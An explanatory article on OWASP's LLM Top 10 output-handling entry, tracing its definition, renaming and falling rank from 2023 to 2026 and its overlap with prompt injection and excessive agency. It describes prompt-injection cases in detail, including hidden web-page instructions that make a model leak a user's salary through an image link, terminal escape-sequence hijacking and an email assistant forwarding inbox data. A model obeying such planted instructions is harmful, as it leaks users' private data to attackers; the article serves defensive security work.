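# OWASP's insecure output handling category: definition, renaming, rank and mappings since 2023

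## What is insecure output handling, and how did OWASP define it in 2023?

Insecure output handling is a security flaw in which an application built on a large language model (LLM) passes the model's text to a web browser, database, command line or other software without checking it first. The name comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that works to improve software security. In 2023, OWASP published a Top 10 of risks for LLM applications, separate from its long-running Top 10 for web applications, and ranked Insecure Output Handling second, under the label LLM02. OWASP renamed the entry in the 2025 list, where it ranked fifth as *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. It ranked tenth in the 2026 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

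In a harmless example of this flaw, a user asks a chatbot for a line of code that makes a web page show a greeting. The model correctly answers with `<script>alert("Hello")</script>`. The user only wanted to read the code, but if the site inserts the reply directly into its page's HTML, the browser runs the script and shows a box with the word "Hello" where the code should have been.

The fault here lies in the page, not the model. The usual fix is output encoding, which rewrites text so that its destination displays or stores it instead of executing it. For a web page, the site replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, which a browser displays as an angle bracket instead of treating it as the start of a tag.

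In programming, a sink is a point where software interprets text as code, a query, a file path or a link. Examples include a browser's HTML parser and a database that runs queries. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues types of software weakness, describes the general failure as one where special characters in the text lead the receiving component to treat data as control information. The problem predates LLMs. An archived OWASP wiki page titled "Improper Output Handling" traces it to applications that pass data along without consistently filtering or sanitizing it.

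An attacker who gets their own script into the chatbot's reply may be able to run it in a victim's browser, which is called cross-site scripting (XSS). Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) makes that browser send requests the victim never intended, such as one to change a password. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) makes a server send unintended requests, and the server can often reach internal systems that outsiders can't. Privilege escalation means gaining rights that nobody granted. Remote code execution is usually the worst of these, because the attacker can run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

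### The first draft and the vote

The LLM list began with Steve Wilson, then chief product officer at the security company Contrast Security. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Wilson recalls collecting research papers in the spring of 2023 and summarizing them with ChatGPT. He gave ChatGPT examples from the web application list and asked it to draft a Top 10 in the same format. He sent the draft to Jeff Williams, who had written the original web list, without mentioning that ChatGPT had produced most of it. Williams encouraged him. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, Wilson worked on version 0.1 alone over one weekend, and OWASP approved the project in May.

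That first draft had no entry for output handling. ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* lists all ten items, including two that later became consequences of insecure output handling: unauthorized code execution in fourth place and SSRF vulnerabilities in fifth. *OWASP Top 10 LLM risks* (Divinsky, 2023) describes both as attacks in which a clever prompt makes the model run a command or send a request that it shouldn't. The remedies it lists are screening prompts, isolating the model from the rest of the system, and auditing and logging its activity, but not checking the model's reply before other software acts on it.

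Both entries had gone by version 0.5. OWASP (2023) said that it had kept half of the "straw man" list and that the rest was new. Insecure Output Handling was one of the new entries. It ranked second, and its possible results included SSRF and remote code execution. It therefore covered much of what the two older entries had covered, although version 0.5 also listed remote code execution as a possible result of Insecure Plugins and Permission Issues. (A plugin here is a function that the model can call.) OWASP had named the old entries after what an attacker achieves, but it named the new one after what the developer failed to do. That is more useful to a developer, since a single unchecked reply can lead to XSS or remote code execution depending on where the application sends it.

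Wilson had expected "10 or 15 people" to take an interest, but the working group soon had 260, ReversingLabs reported. By the final version, OWASP (2023) counted nearly 500 experts, over 125 of whom contributed actively. The group brainstormed for a month and wrote up 43 distinct threats (Infosecurity Magazine reports "over 45"). It cut these to ten in several rounds of voting, and sub-teams then worked on each entry and put it out for public review.

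Infosecurity Magazine reported that the ten entries are ranked by criticality. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group, told the magazine that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it, while insecure plugins came lower because not every application has plugins. By that reasoning, second place fits insecure output handling reasonably well, since nearly every application does something with the model's text. But the ranking rests on expert opinion, so LLM02's position in 2023 doesn't measure how often attackers had exploited the flaw. Wilson told ReversingLabs that he expected to bring in more data from real breaches later, as other OWASP lists do.

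### Four versions of the definition

OWASP has changed how it classifies insecure output handling. In version 0.5, with entries dated July 1, 2023, OWASP (2023) called it "a type of prompt injection vulnerability". Prompt injection is input that changes a model's behavior against the developer's intent. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it is in a web page or document that the model reads. Under this first definition, insecure output handling arises when a plugin or application "blindly accepts" the model's output and passes it directly to backend functions (code on the server), privileged functions (code with special rights) or client-side functions (code in the user's browser).

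For version 0.9, the release candidate, OWASP (2023) merged two other entries, added a new one and had at least 12 experts examine each item, but did not change the definition of insecure output handling. It rewrote the one-line summary at the front of the document, which from then on described LLM output that "is accepted without scrutiny, exposing backend systems".

OWASP (2023) dropped the prompt injection phrase in version 1.0, published on August 1. In that version, the vulnerability arises when "a downstream component blindly accepts" LLM output without proper scrutiny. A downstream component is any part of the application that receives the model's text, so the new wording covers much more than plugins. Dropping the phrase was right, because a flaw that can cause damage without prompt injection is hard to class as a type of prompt injection. A scenario added since version 0.5 helps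 show this. A chat feature turns users' requests into database queries, and a user asks for a query that deletes every table. The model writes it as asked, without any hidden instruction or trick. The application then runs the query without checking it, and the data is lost.

Version 1.1 followed on October 16, 2023. Ads Dawson of the AI company Cohere led the work, which addressed 35 suggestions from the community. OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) lists streamlining the definitions and clarifying the differences between related risks among the update's aims. In this version, Insecure Output Handling "refers specifically to insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's outputs before they go to other components and systems. (Validation rejects text that doesn't have the expected form, and sanitization removes or alters the dangerous parts.)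 OWASP also added a sentence to distinguish the entry from Overreliance, its entry on placing too much trust in what models write.

A small change in wording between version 1.0 in August and version 1.1 in October moved the fault to an earlier step. Version 1.0 places it in the component that accepts the model's output. This seems slightly misplaced when that component is a command line or a database, which is designed to carry out the commands it receives. Version 1.1 places the fault in what the application does, or fails to do, with the output before passing it to the next component. The application's own developers usually write this code and can fix it.

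OWASP's version 1.1 kept the one-line summary from version 0.9 unchanged, so its overview page reflects an older idea than the definition a few pages later. The list of consequences in the full text also stayed the same from version 0.5 onward: XSS and CSRF in browsers, and SSRF, privilege escalation or remote code execution on backend systems. So did the argument that prompts can control what the model writes, and that passing on its output therefore resembles giving users indirect access to additional functionality.

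### What LLM02 contained in version 1.1

The complete text, which OWASP also put on the web as OWASP's *LLM02*, is short. After the definition come three conditions that can make the damage worse:

- The application gives the model more privileges than its end users are supposed to have, which opens the way to privilege escalation or remote code execution.
- The application is open to indirect prompt injection, through which an attacker could gain privileged access to another user's environment.
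- Third-party plugins do not adequately validate what they receive. This condition is new in version 1.1, and it brings the receiving component's share of the blame back in.

In one common example, an application passes the model's output directly to a system shell, or to a function such as `exec` or `eval` that runs any text it is given as code. This results in remote code execution. In another common example, the model produces JavaScript or Markdown (a simple formatting notation that many chat pages convert to HTML), the application returns it to a user, and the browser interprets it. This results in XSS, in the same way as in the greeting box example.

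OWASP recommends three measures. Developers should treat the model as any other user, with a "zero-trust approach", in which no component is trusted just because it is inside the system, and validate its responses before they reach backend functions. They should follow the Application Security Verification Standard, OWASP's general set of security requirements for applications, when they validate and sanitize. They should also encode output returned to users so that JavaScript or Markdown in it does not run. Version 0.5 already included the first and third measures. Version 1.0 added the reference to the standard, and version 1.1 added the zero-trust wording.

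The entry ends with four attack scenarios. In the first, a chatbot uses a plugin that also offers administrative functions meant for a different, privileged model. The chatbot's general-purpose model passes its response to the plugin without validation, and the plugin shuts down for maintenance. Version 1.0 described a more direct attack, in which the application fed the model's response into a function that executes system commands.

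In the second scenario, a user asks a tool to summarize a web page that contains an indirect prompt injection. The injection instructs the model to collect sensitive content from the site or the conversation, which the model then encodes and sends to the attacker's server. OWASP doesn't explain in the scenario how a model that only writes text can send anything, but its prompt injection entry in the same document describes one way. The model inserts an image link, which is the sink, with a summary of the conversation in its web address. The user's browser sends that summary to the attacker when it tries to load the image.

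The third scenario is the deleted database. The fourth is XSS again. A web application generates content from users' prompts without sanitizing it, an attacker submits a prompt that makes the model return malicious JavaScript, and the script runs in a victim's browser. OWASP then says, oddly, that "insufficient validation of prompts" enabled the attack. That sounds like the first draft's advice to screen inputs, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the entry or with the scenario's opening, where the missing step is output sanitization. Screening prompts may stop some attackers, but the user who asked for a greeting script wrote an innocent prompt and still got a script that the page would run.

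### The model as any other user

The second and third measures depend on the idea behind the first. Web developers already assume that any text from strangers could be an attack, so they check it before it reaches a sink and encode it before they display it. OWASP's advice applies the same rule to the model's text, so developers can follow it without a theory of how language models go wrong.

OWASP advises developers to treat a model's reply as untrusted because anyone who supplies part of the prompt has some influence over the reply. With indirect prompt injection, that includes the author of any web page the model reads. A reply can therefore deserve no more trust than the least trustworthy text that went into it, even though it comes from inside the application and the developer chose the model and wrote its standing instructions. In the prompt injection entry of version 1.1, OWASP told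 developers to treat the LLM as "an untrusted user". According to the same entry, LLMs do not separate instructions from external data, so no prevention within the model is foolproof, which is a reason to place the checks outside it.

The entry is about output, but it recommends input validation because the model's output is the next component's input, and the harm happens in that component.

The comparison with a user is imperfect in one respect. An ordinary user has an account with limited permissions, while a model often acts with the permissions of the whole application, which is the first of OWASP's three aggravating conditions. In the database scenario, a query that deletes every table is valid SQL, the language of database queries, so a syntax check would let it through, and encoding it for display wouldn't help. The protections that would work are a rule about which queries the person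 at the keyboard may run and a database account that cannot delete tables. Few sites would let a stranger run raw SQL on their database, so a developer who treats the model as "any other user" wouldn't let it do so either.

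## What changed in the 2025 and 2026 lists?

OWASP published the 2025 list on November 18, 2024. It renamed the entry Improper Output Handling and doubled the total number of conditions, examples, measures and scenarios in it from 12 to 24, but did not change the definition. In the 2026 list, OWASP widened the entry again to cover terminals and programs that automatically load linked images. The entry fell from second place to fifth in the 2025 list and tenth in the 2026 list.

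### From "Insecure" to "Improper"

Apart from the name, the definition in the 2025 list matches the one from October 2023 word for word. OWASP kept the sentence that distinguishes the entry from Overreliance, although the 2025 list has no entry called Overreliance. OWASP replaced "plugins" with "extensions" throughout.

The 2025 entry covers the same flaws under a new name, and OWASP's page gives no reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that "improper" was already the usual word. MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has titles such as "Improper Input Validation", and OWASP's archived wiki page on the problem already used the new name. "Improper" is also slightly more exact than "insecure", because it describes the developer's mistake rather than the result.

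The old name is still in use. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Insecure output handling* treats the old and new names as synonyms, and *Insecure Output Handling in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Naik, Naik and Naik, 2026) uses only the old one in its title. A literature search therefore needs to include both names.

The numbers are more confusing than the names because LLM05 meant supply chain vulnerabilities in 2023, output handling in 2025 and data poisoning in 2026, so it is ambiguous without the year. OWASP's website was also inconsistent at first about which list was current. The resource page for the 2026 list is dated August 3, 2026, but Eric, a blogger on the Taiwanese site iThome, found on August 12 that OWASP's main page for the project still presented the 2025 list as the latest.

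### What OWASP added in 2025

The 2023 examples covered shells and browsers. OWASP added three more sinks in 2025: database queries, file paths and email templates.

Path traversal can occur when an application uses a model's output as the file name for a report. If the output is `../../settings`, each `..` moves up one folder, and the application may overwrite a file outside the intended folder. In an email template, unescaped output can insert an attacker's phishing link into a message that a company sends under its own name.

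The database example is SQL injection, in which text that should only be a value changes the query around it. OWASP recommends parameterized queries, in which the developer writes the query in advance with a placeholder, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`, and sends the model's text separately to fill it. The database then treats that text as a customer's name, even if it contains SQL.

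OWASP recommends parameterized queries for all database operations that involve model output, but they help only when the model supplies a value for a fixed query. In the deleted database scenario, which OWASP carried over from 2023, the model writes the whole query, so there is no separate value to parameterize and the tables are still deleted. A restricted database account would prevent this, but none of the seven measures in the 2025 text specifies one.

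Another new measure is context-aware encoding, which means encoding text according to where it will be used. For example, the apostrophe in the name O'Brien is harmless in the text of a web page, but in an SQL query it can end the quoted text early, so that the database reads whatever follows as part of the query. An angle bracket is dangerous in HTML but harmless inside quoted text in SQL. No single cleaning step can therefore make a model's reply safe for every destination, and developers have to handle each one separately. The 2023 text left context-aware encoding to OWASP's general security standard.

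OWASP also recommends a strict content security policy, a set of rules a site sends to the browser about where scripts and other content may come from. If an attacker's script gets past the encoding, the browser can still refuse to run it. OWASP mentions the policy only as a defense against XSS, but it can also limit where images come from, which would help against the trick in which an image link carries a user's conversation to an attacker's server.

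The last new measure is logging and monitoring to detect unusual patterns in the model's output. Two of the three new aggravating conditions are too little monitoring and logging, and no rate limiting or anomaly detection. Neither creates the flaw, but both give an attacker more time and more attempts. The third condition, a lack of proper encoding for different contexts, seems misplaced because a missing encoding step is itself improper output handling by OWASP's own definition.

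The two new scenarios are less convincing than the new measures. In one, an attacker manipulates a model that writes marketing emails into including malicious JavaScript, which runs in "vulnerable email clients". Most email programs don't run scripts, so the phishing attack in OWASP's list of examples seems more realistic.

In the other scenario, a software company uses a model to generate code. The code may contain vulnerabilities, or the model may invent a software package. An attacker can publish malware under the invented name and wait for a developer to download it. This is a real risk, but it fits the entry poorly because the main failure is that a person trusts what the model wrote, which belongs to Overreliance by the entry's own definition. OWASP recommends reviewing the code and verifying the packages.

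OWASP left the rest of the 2023 text almost untouched, including the odd sentence about "insufficient validation of prompts".

### From second place to fifth

In 2024 the project's members voted on old and newly proposed entries, merged some of them, and then voted on the order. OWASP's page for the 2025 entry gives the final order but no vote counts, so it doesn't show how close output handling came to fourth place.

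| Rank | 2023 list | 2025 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| 2 | **Insecure Output Handling** | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| 3 | Training Data Poisoning | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| 4 | Model Denial of Service | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| 5 | Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | **Improper Output Handling** | Data and Model Poisoning |
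| 6 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| 7 | Insecure Plugin Design | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
| 8 | Excessive Agency | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| 9 | Overreliance | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| 10 | Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | **Improper Output Handling** |

Three entries passed output handling in the 2025 list. Sensitive Information Disclosure, which covers leaks of personal data and business secrets, rose from sixth to second. Supply Chain, which covers compromised third-party models, data and software, rose from fifth to third. Data and Model Poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data that shapes a model, passed output handling even though it fell from third to fourth.

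Steve Wilson later said in an OWASP press release (2026) that the 2025 list captured what practitioners saw as generative AI "rapidly moved into the enterprise". That may explain the first two rises, since a company that connects a model to its own records has more secrets to leak and more suppliers to worry about. His comment explains little about output handling, and the new order doesn't imply that developers had become better at it.

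### How OWASP ranked the entries in 2026

In 2026 OWASP began to use data from real incidents, as Wilson had expected in 2023. He told ReversingLabs that it was the first time in three years that the project had enough data for it to "really weigh into the decision making".

The project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and from a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers, programs that sort each record into a category. The classifiers sorted the 6,639 records (86%) that had enough detail. OWASP combined the incident data with a vote of practitioners, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight.

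According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders gave two reasons for this split: the list is a consensus product, and a single noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. With a quarter of the weight, incident data can move an entry by a tier when it differs greatly from the vote, but it can't rewrite the list.

The votes and the incident data differed most on two other entries. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's summary that quotes the list at several points, reports that practitioners voted prompt injection first, though incidents alone would have left it outside the top ten. Voters put misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents and ended up seventh.

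Output handling fell from fifth to tenth, the largest fall on the list. Neither Invicti nor ReversingLabs gives the category's separate ranks in the vote and the incident count, so it is unclear from their accounts whether practitioners had stopped worrying about the flaw, few recorded incidents involved it, or both.

The final order can't have been based on a simple weighted average of the vote and incident ranks. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh or lower by incidents, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti says that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If both put it second, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place ahead of prompt injection. OWASP must therefore have used more detailed data than ranks, such as shares of the vote, or made an allowance for prompt injection.

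The vote carries three-quarters of the weight, so an entry is unlikely to finish last unless voters also ranked it fairly low. The fall from fifth to tenth was probably mostly due to a change in what practitioners worry about, with the incidents adding to the fall or reducing it by an unknown amount.

Practitioners might worry less about this flaw partly because it has known remedies. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that prompt injection has "no equivalent of the parameterized query", because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. For output handling, parameterized queries are one of the available remedies. Practitioners who vote for the problems they can't solve would rank it low, even if many applications still get it wrong. This is a guess about the voters, and OWASP's published order can't confirm it.

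### Terminals and automatic downloads

OWASP widened the entry in the same edition. According to Invicti, it now explicitly covers terminals and code editors that interpret control sequences, and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output.

A terminal is the text window where programmers type commands. It displays most characters as they are but treats certain sequences that begin with an invisible escape character as instructions. These ANSI escape sequences can change the text's color or make it blink. MITRE notes that they can also move the cursor, clear the screen, create fake prompts and, in some terminals, run arbitrary code.

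Language models can write these sequences too. Embrace The Red's 2024 blog post *Terminal DiLLMa* credits the researcher Leon Derczynski with describing this, and explains how an attacker could use prompt injection to hijack the terminal of someone running an LLM-powered tool. For example, a coding assistant might read a file from a stranger's project that contains hidden instructions to include an escape sequence in its reply. The sequence could then clear the screen and draw a fake password prompt.

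This is the greeting script again, with a terminal in place of the browser. HTML encoding, the usual defense for web pages, doesn't work here because it replaces angle brackets but leaves the escape character unchanged. The tool has to remove or neutralize that character before it prints the reply. A developer who followed the 2025 advice on context-aware encoding would already do this, provided they thought of the terminal as a sink. Many probably didn't, since a terminal seems only to display text and the 2025 entry never mentioned one.

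The second addition to the 2026 output handling entry covers data theft through chat windows and other programs that automatically load images linked in the model's output. In 2023, OWASP explained this image link trick only in its prompt injection entry.

It also broadens the idea of unsafe output a little, because nothing runs as code, as it would in an XSS attack. The output is a valid image link and the program handles it as its developer intended, but the address in the link causes the harm. Encoding the whole reply would stop the leak but also block every legitimate image. It is more practical to load images only from permitted addresses, or to require the user's approval before loading anything.

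### What tenth place means

Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer who created OWASP's DockSec tool, warned against reading the fall in rank as a sign of safety. He told ReversingLabs that output handling dropped "because everything above it got more urgent". ReversingLabs presents the remark as being about embedding weaknesses, even though Patel names output handling. Invicti gives nearly the same explanation for the drop.

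The warning is sound, but the explanation is too generous. Five entries passed output handling in 2026, even though two of them fell one place: Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which covers flaws in the document stores that applications search on a model's behalf, and Hidden Context Exposure, a broader version of System Prompt Leakage that covers instructions and other material users aren't supposed to see. Supply Chain and poisoning also fell. All four may have become more urgent in absolute terms, but a ranking can't show that. OWASP's combined score put output handling below every other entry on the list, including these four.

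The rank also depends on how OWASP divides the subject. System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses had no separate entries in 2023. OWASP could reasonably have treated leaked instructions as a kind of Sensitive Information Disclosure, in which case output handling might now be ninth without any change in the danger. Output handling also ranks above some categories that OWASP considered but left off the list. There must have been more than ten categories, because prompt injection fell outside the top ten when ranked by incidents.

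Incident counts are also imperfect, because the count for each entry depends on how the classifiers treat an incident with two causes. For example, if a hidden instruction on a web page makes a model write a script and a chat window runs it, the incident is both a prompt injection and a failure of output handling. Public databases also miss problems that companies find and fix without disclosing them.

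Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's argument that the number of recorded incidents understates the risk of prompt injection, because teams work hard to prevent it and fewer clean exploits reach a public database. The same could be true of output handling, since web developers have defended against XSS and SQL injection for decades.

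But this argument is hard to test, and it can be used to explain almost any low count. A type of incident may be rare because defenders work hard to prevent it or because attackers have little success with it, and the count would be low either way. To distinguish between these explanations, OWASP would need to know how often applications have the flaw, which incident reports can't show but security tests on a broad sample of applications could.

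Some entries are also harder to place in a single ranking than others. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 list that arranges the risks in rings, with the ways into a system on the outside and the final damage in the center. Output handling is in the middle ring, among the "amplifiers". Amplifiers usually don't start an attack, but they can make a successful prompt injection lead to stolen data or a dangerous action instead of just a wrong answer from a chatbot. Their importance depends on what they amplify, so it is difficult to rank them from one to ten. But this can't be the whole reason for output handling's low rank, because Excessive Agency is in the same ring and rose to third.

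The overall advice in the 2026 list also makes tenth place look less dismissive. OWASP tells developers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to build the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. Infosecurity Magazine reports that, for prompt injection, OWASP recommends limiting what the model may do and what its outputs "are permitted to reach". Developers who follow that advice for prompt injection, the first entry, will already be doing part of what the tenth requires.

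## How does the entry differ from prompt injection and excessive agency?

Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency cover different steps in one chain of events:

1. Untrusted text, such as a web page or an email, reaches the model. Prompt Injection covers text that changes the model's behavior against the developer's intent.
2. The model produces output.
3. A downstream component, such as a browser or a database, interprets the output. Improper Output Handling covers the check that should come before this step.
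4. An action follows, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Excessive Agency covers systems that have more functions, permissions or autonomy than their task needs.

In its 2023 list, OWASP distinguished Excessive Agency from Insecure Output Handling, which it said was about "insufficient scrutiny of LLM outputs". *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* puts this distinction in a separate note, which still uses the name Insecure Output Handling even though OWASP renamed that entry in the same edition. The distinction probably survives in the 2026 list, since the Japanese IT company NTT Data Intellilink (2026) reports in the second part of *Why Read the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 Now?* that OWASP added nothing special to the Excessive Agency text that year.

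The note does not define Excessive Agency, which covers damaging actions that follow from a model's output "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The cause may be an attacker, a badly written prompt or a poor model.

A rough way to tell improper output handling from excessive agency is to look at what the downstream component did. If it treated the model's output as code, a command or an address that the developer never meant it to act on, the problem is improper output handling. If it correctly carried out a normal request that the model should never have been able to make, the problem is excessive agency.

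### The summarizer and the mail assistant

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a job offer with a salary of $52,000, then asks it to summarize a web page about the employer. The page contains hidden instructions for the model to end its reply with an image link whose address includes what the user has said. The model complies, and the address ends in `?note=salary+52000`. The chat window converts the link to an image, the user's browser requests it from the attacker's server, and the attacker reads the salary in the server's log. The user sees a normal summary and perhaps a broken image.

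The developer could have stopped this at several points. When the page reaches the model, the application can mark it as external content, as OWASP recommended in the 2023 list. This makes the attack less likely to work but can't rule it out. Of the five measures OWASP listed under Prompt Injection that year, only this one is meant to stop the injected text from influencing the model. The others mostly limit the damage afterwards, for example by restricting the model's privileges.

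The application can remove all image links from the reply before the chat window displays it. A guide by cloudstreet-dev calls this trivial and recommends it for products whose model has no reason to show images. A content security policy that restricts where images come from is a useful second layer, because the browser enforces it even if the application's filter has a bug. An ordinary link can carry the same data, but it is less reliable for the attacker because the user has to click it.

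The developer can also limit what an attacker can steal by summarizing the page in a separate session that doesn't include the conversation. The security training company HackerDNA reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* that the 2026 list cites the "lethal trifecta", a check from the programmer Simon Willison. Under this check, an agent is in danger when it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these blocks the attack. In the summarizer, automatic image loading lets the model communicate with the outside.

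OWASP's main example of Excessive Agency is an assistant that summarizes a person's incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer chose an extension that can also send them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. In the 2023 version, the model only sent spam.

Here the model's request to send an email is well formed, with a valid address and an ordinary body. It contains no script to encode or query to parameterize, and the extension works as its developer intended. OWASP gives three ways to prevent the attack: using an extension that can only read mail, logging in with read-only access, or requiring the user to review each message and press "send". Limiting how many emails the assistant can send would reduce the damage but not prevent the attack.

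The first two fixes don't take away anything the user needs, because a summarizer never has to send mail. They wouldn't work for an assistant that writes replies, so that assistant would have to rely on the user's approval. Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, objected to the whole approach, telling ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps. That may be a reasonable concern about an agent that repairs software, but it doesn't justify letting a summarizer send email.

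In both examples, private text reaches an attacker. The mail assistant has an obvious way to send it, while the summarizer has one that its developer probably didn't notice. A chat window that loads any image lets the model send short messages to any server, so the summarizer arguably has excessive functionality too. It still makes sense for OWASP to cover automatic image loading under output handling, because the most direct fix is to change how the application displays the reply.

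### Where the boundaries fail

The deleted database example fits Excessive Agency better than output handling, where OWASP lists it, because the query is valid and neither encoding nor parameterized queries would stop it.

The Excessive Agency entry has the better remedy. OWASP describes an agent that uses a product database to recommend purchases. The agent might need to read the products table, but it should not be able to access other tables or insert, change or delete records. The permissions of its database account should enforce these limits.

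OWASP's choice is defensible because, although OWASP says the tables are lost if the query "is not scrutinized", an application could scrutinize it by rejecting anything except a request to read data. But the application would then have to recognize every dangerous form of SQL, while a database account without permission to delete tables can't delete them however the model phrases the query. Dave Hayes of the login software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is probabilistic. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells developers both to avoid running model-written SQL directly and to limit privileges so that a failure of output handling does less damage.

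A read-only account isn't always enough, because if a table holds many customers' records, a valid query can return another customer's data. OWASP also covers this under Excessive Agency, where it recommends that an extension act with the permissions of the individual user it is working for.

Another of the entry's scenarios has the same problem. The chatbot plugin that shuts down for maintenance offers administrative functions that the chatbot doesn't need, just as the mail extension offers a sending function. OWASP blames missing output validation, but denying the chatbot access to those functions would be simpler.

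OWASP's excessive agency entry also overlaps with insecure output handling, because one of its examples involves a missing check on the model's output. In that example of excessive functionality, a plugin should run one specific shell command but fails to block others.

The category overlaps just as much with Prompt Injection. In the 2023 list, OWASP described the image link attack under Prompt Injection and a very similar attack on a website summarizer under output handling. In another prompt injection scenario, an attacker makes a support chatbot exploit "the lack of output validation in the backend function to send e-mails". NTT Data Intellilink reports that in 2026 OWASP added an example in which someone plants text in an issue tracker, where programmers report bugs. A user's model reads this text, which is a prompt injection, and copies out private code or databases. The attack is so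 damaging because the model uses its own elevated credentials.

Output can do harm without an attacker, so despite these overlaps, output handling isn't a subset of prompt injection, although OWASP's early definition called it one. Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete a folder called `project old`. The model writes `rm -r project old`, without quotation marks around the name, and the application passes the command to a shell. The shell treats the space as a separator and deletes two other folders, `project` and `old`, if they exist. A narrow function that deletes one named folder would have avoided this by treating the whole name as a single value.

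Prompt injection can succeed even when the application handles the output properly. In one of OWASP's 2023 scenarios, a job applicant's résumé contains hidden text that makes the model recommend them. The reply is ordinary prose, so encoding it doesn't prevent the harm, which occurs when a recruiter believes it. MITRE's CWE catalogue likewise has separate entries for a model's input and its output.

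### Insecure Plugin Design

The 2023 list also had a related entry, Insecure Plugin Design (LLM07), which covered the plugins that receive a model's output. A badly designed plugin might take everything in a single text field instead of separate inputs, or accept raw SQL instead of values. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a plugin accepts a WHERE clause, the part of an SQL query that selects which records to return, and adds it to its own query, which lets an attacker change what the query does.

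OWASP told plugin developers to require separate inputs wherever possible and to check their type and range. For example, a plugin that looks up orders could accept only a whole number between 1 and 999,999, so a sentence, a script or SQL would fail the check.

In both entries, the model's text reaches a sink without an adequate check. Output handling is mainly about the application that sends the text, while Insecure Plugin Design was about the plugin that receives it. OWASP covered third-party plugins in a separate supply chain entry. Dividing responsibility this way helps decide who should fix a flaw, but it makes a single incident hard to classify. With the WHERE clause, both the application that sent the text and the plugin that received it should have checked it.

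The 2025 list has no entry for plugin design. The consultancy Elevate Consult describes it as "folded into Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling", and OWASP's text supports this. The 2025 version of Excessive Agency adds recommendations to follow OWASP's general security standard, with a focus on cleaning inputs, and to use automated security testing during development. Both were in Insecure Plugin Design in 2023. Improper Output Handling kept the condition about third-party plugins that don't validate their inputs.

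OWASP left the advice about type and range checks out of both entries. That is a pity, because it was more specific than most of what OWASP kept and applies to any function a model can call.

### Overreliance and the invented package

OWASP separates output handling, which deals with output before the application passes it on, from Overreliance, which is about depending too much on the output's accuracy and appropriateness. The greeting script from the chatbot example was a correct answer but unsafe to insert into the page, so an accuracy check would usually miss the problem. A check for unsafe output would usually miss an invented court case, because a web page can display it safely.

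OWASP reframed Overreliance as Misinformation in the 2025 list. Eric, the iThome blogger, connects the two by describing the sink in Misinformation as a person's trust, or a downstream process that trusts the model.

The example of a software package invented by a model has appeared under a different entry in each edition. In 2023, OWASP used it to illustrate Overreliance, describing a developer who trusts a model's suggestion and adds a malicious package to the company's software. In 2025, OWASP put a similar scenario under output handling. According to HackerDNA, the 2026 edition puts the attack under Supply Chain, with the name "slopsquatting".

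All three choices are defensible, depending on how the package gets installed. If a developer reads the name and installs the package, the main mistake is misplaced trust. If a coding agent runs the install command, the package installer is a downstream component acting on unchecked output, and the application could first compare the name with a list of approved packages. In both cases the malware arrives through the software supply chain.

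The boundary with Misinformation becomes harder to maintain as automation spreads. Invicti reports that the 2026 version covers wrong answers that drive tool calls, produce code or authorize actions. Suppose a customer service model outputs a refund of $900 when the customer is owed $90. The number is in the right format, and encoding it would not correct the amount. A range check would catch the error only if the developer had set the limit below $900, and it would miss a wrong refund of $95.

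In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the security company Mend.io reads the incident data as evidence that the most expensive failures have no attacker. The data doesn't seem to show that these failures are the most expensive. In the passage that Invicti quotes, OWASP says this kind of failure "lands more often than the vote assumes", which describes frequency, not cost. Still, if wrong answers cause many incidents, developers need to check whether a model's output is true as well as whether it is safe to interpret.

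### OWASP's case for overlap

OWASP presents its entries as overlapping. Eric reports that a dashed outline in the 2026 ring diagram marks a risk that belongs in more than one ring. All four amplifiers have this outline, including Excessive Agency and Improper Output Handling. Excessive Agency can also be a way into the system, for example when an attacker has compromised a tool that the model called earlier.

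The diagram shows attacks moving inward, from the entry points to the final damage, and defense working outward. Developers start with the outcomes they can't accept, then decide what each ring has to block. On this view, the right order for fixing the ten risks depends on which losses would be unacceptable for the particular system.

Overlap is useful to someone building a system this way. The summarizer attack works only if several things go wrong, and a developer who reads just one of the relevant entries should still find a way to stop it. Strict boundaries would force OWASP to put the attack in only one entry.

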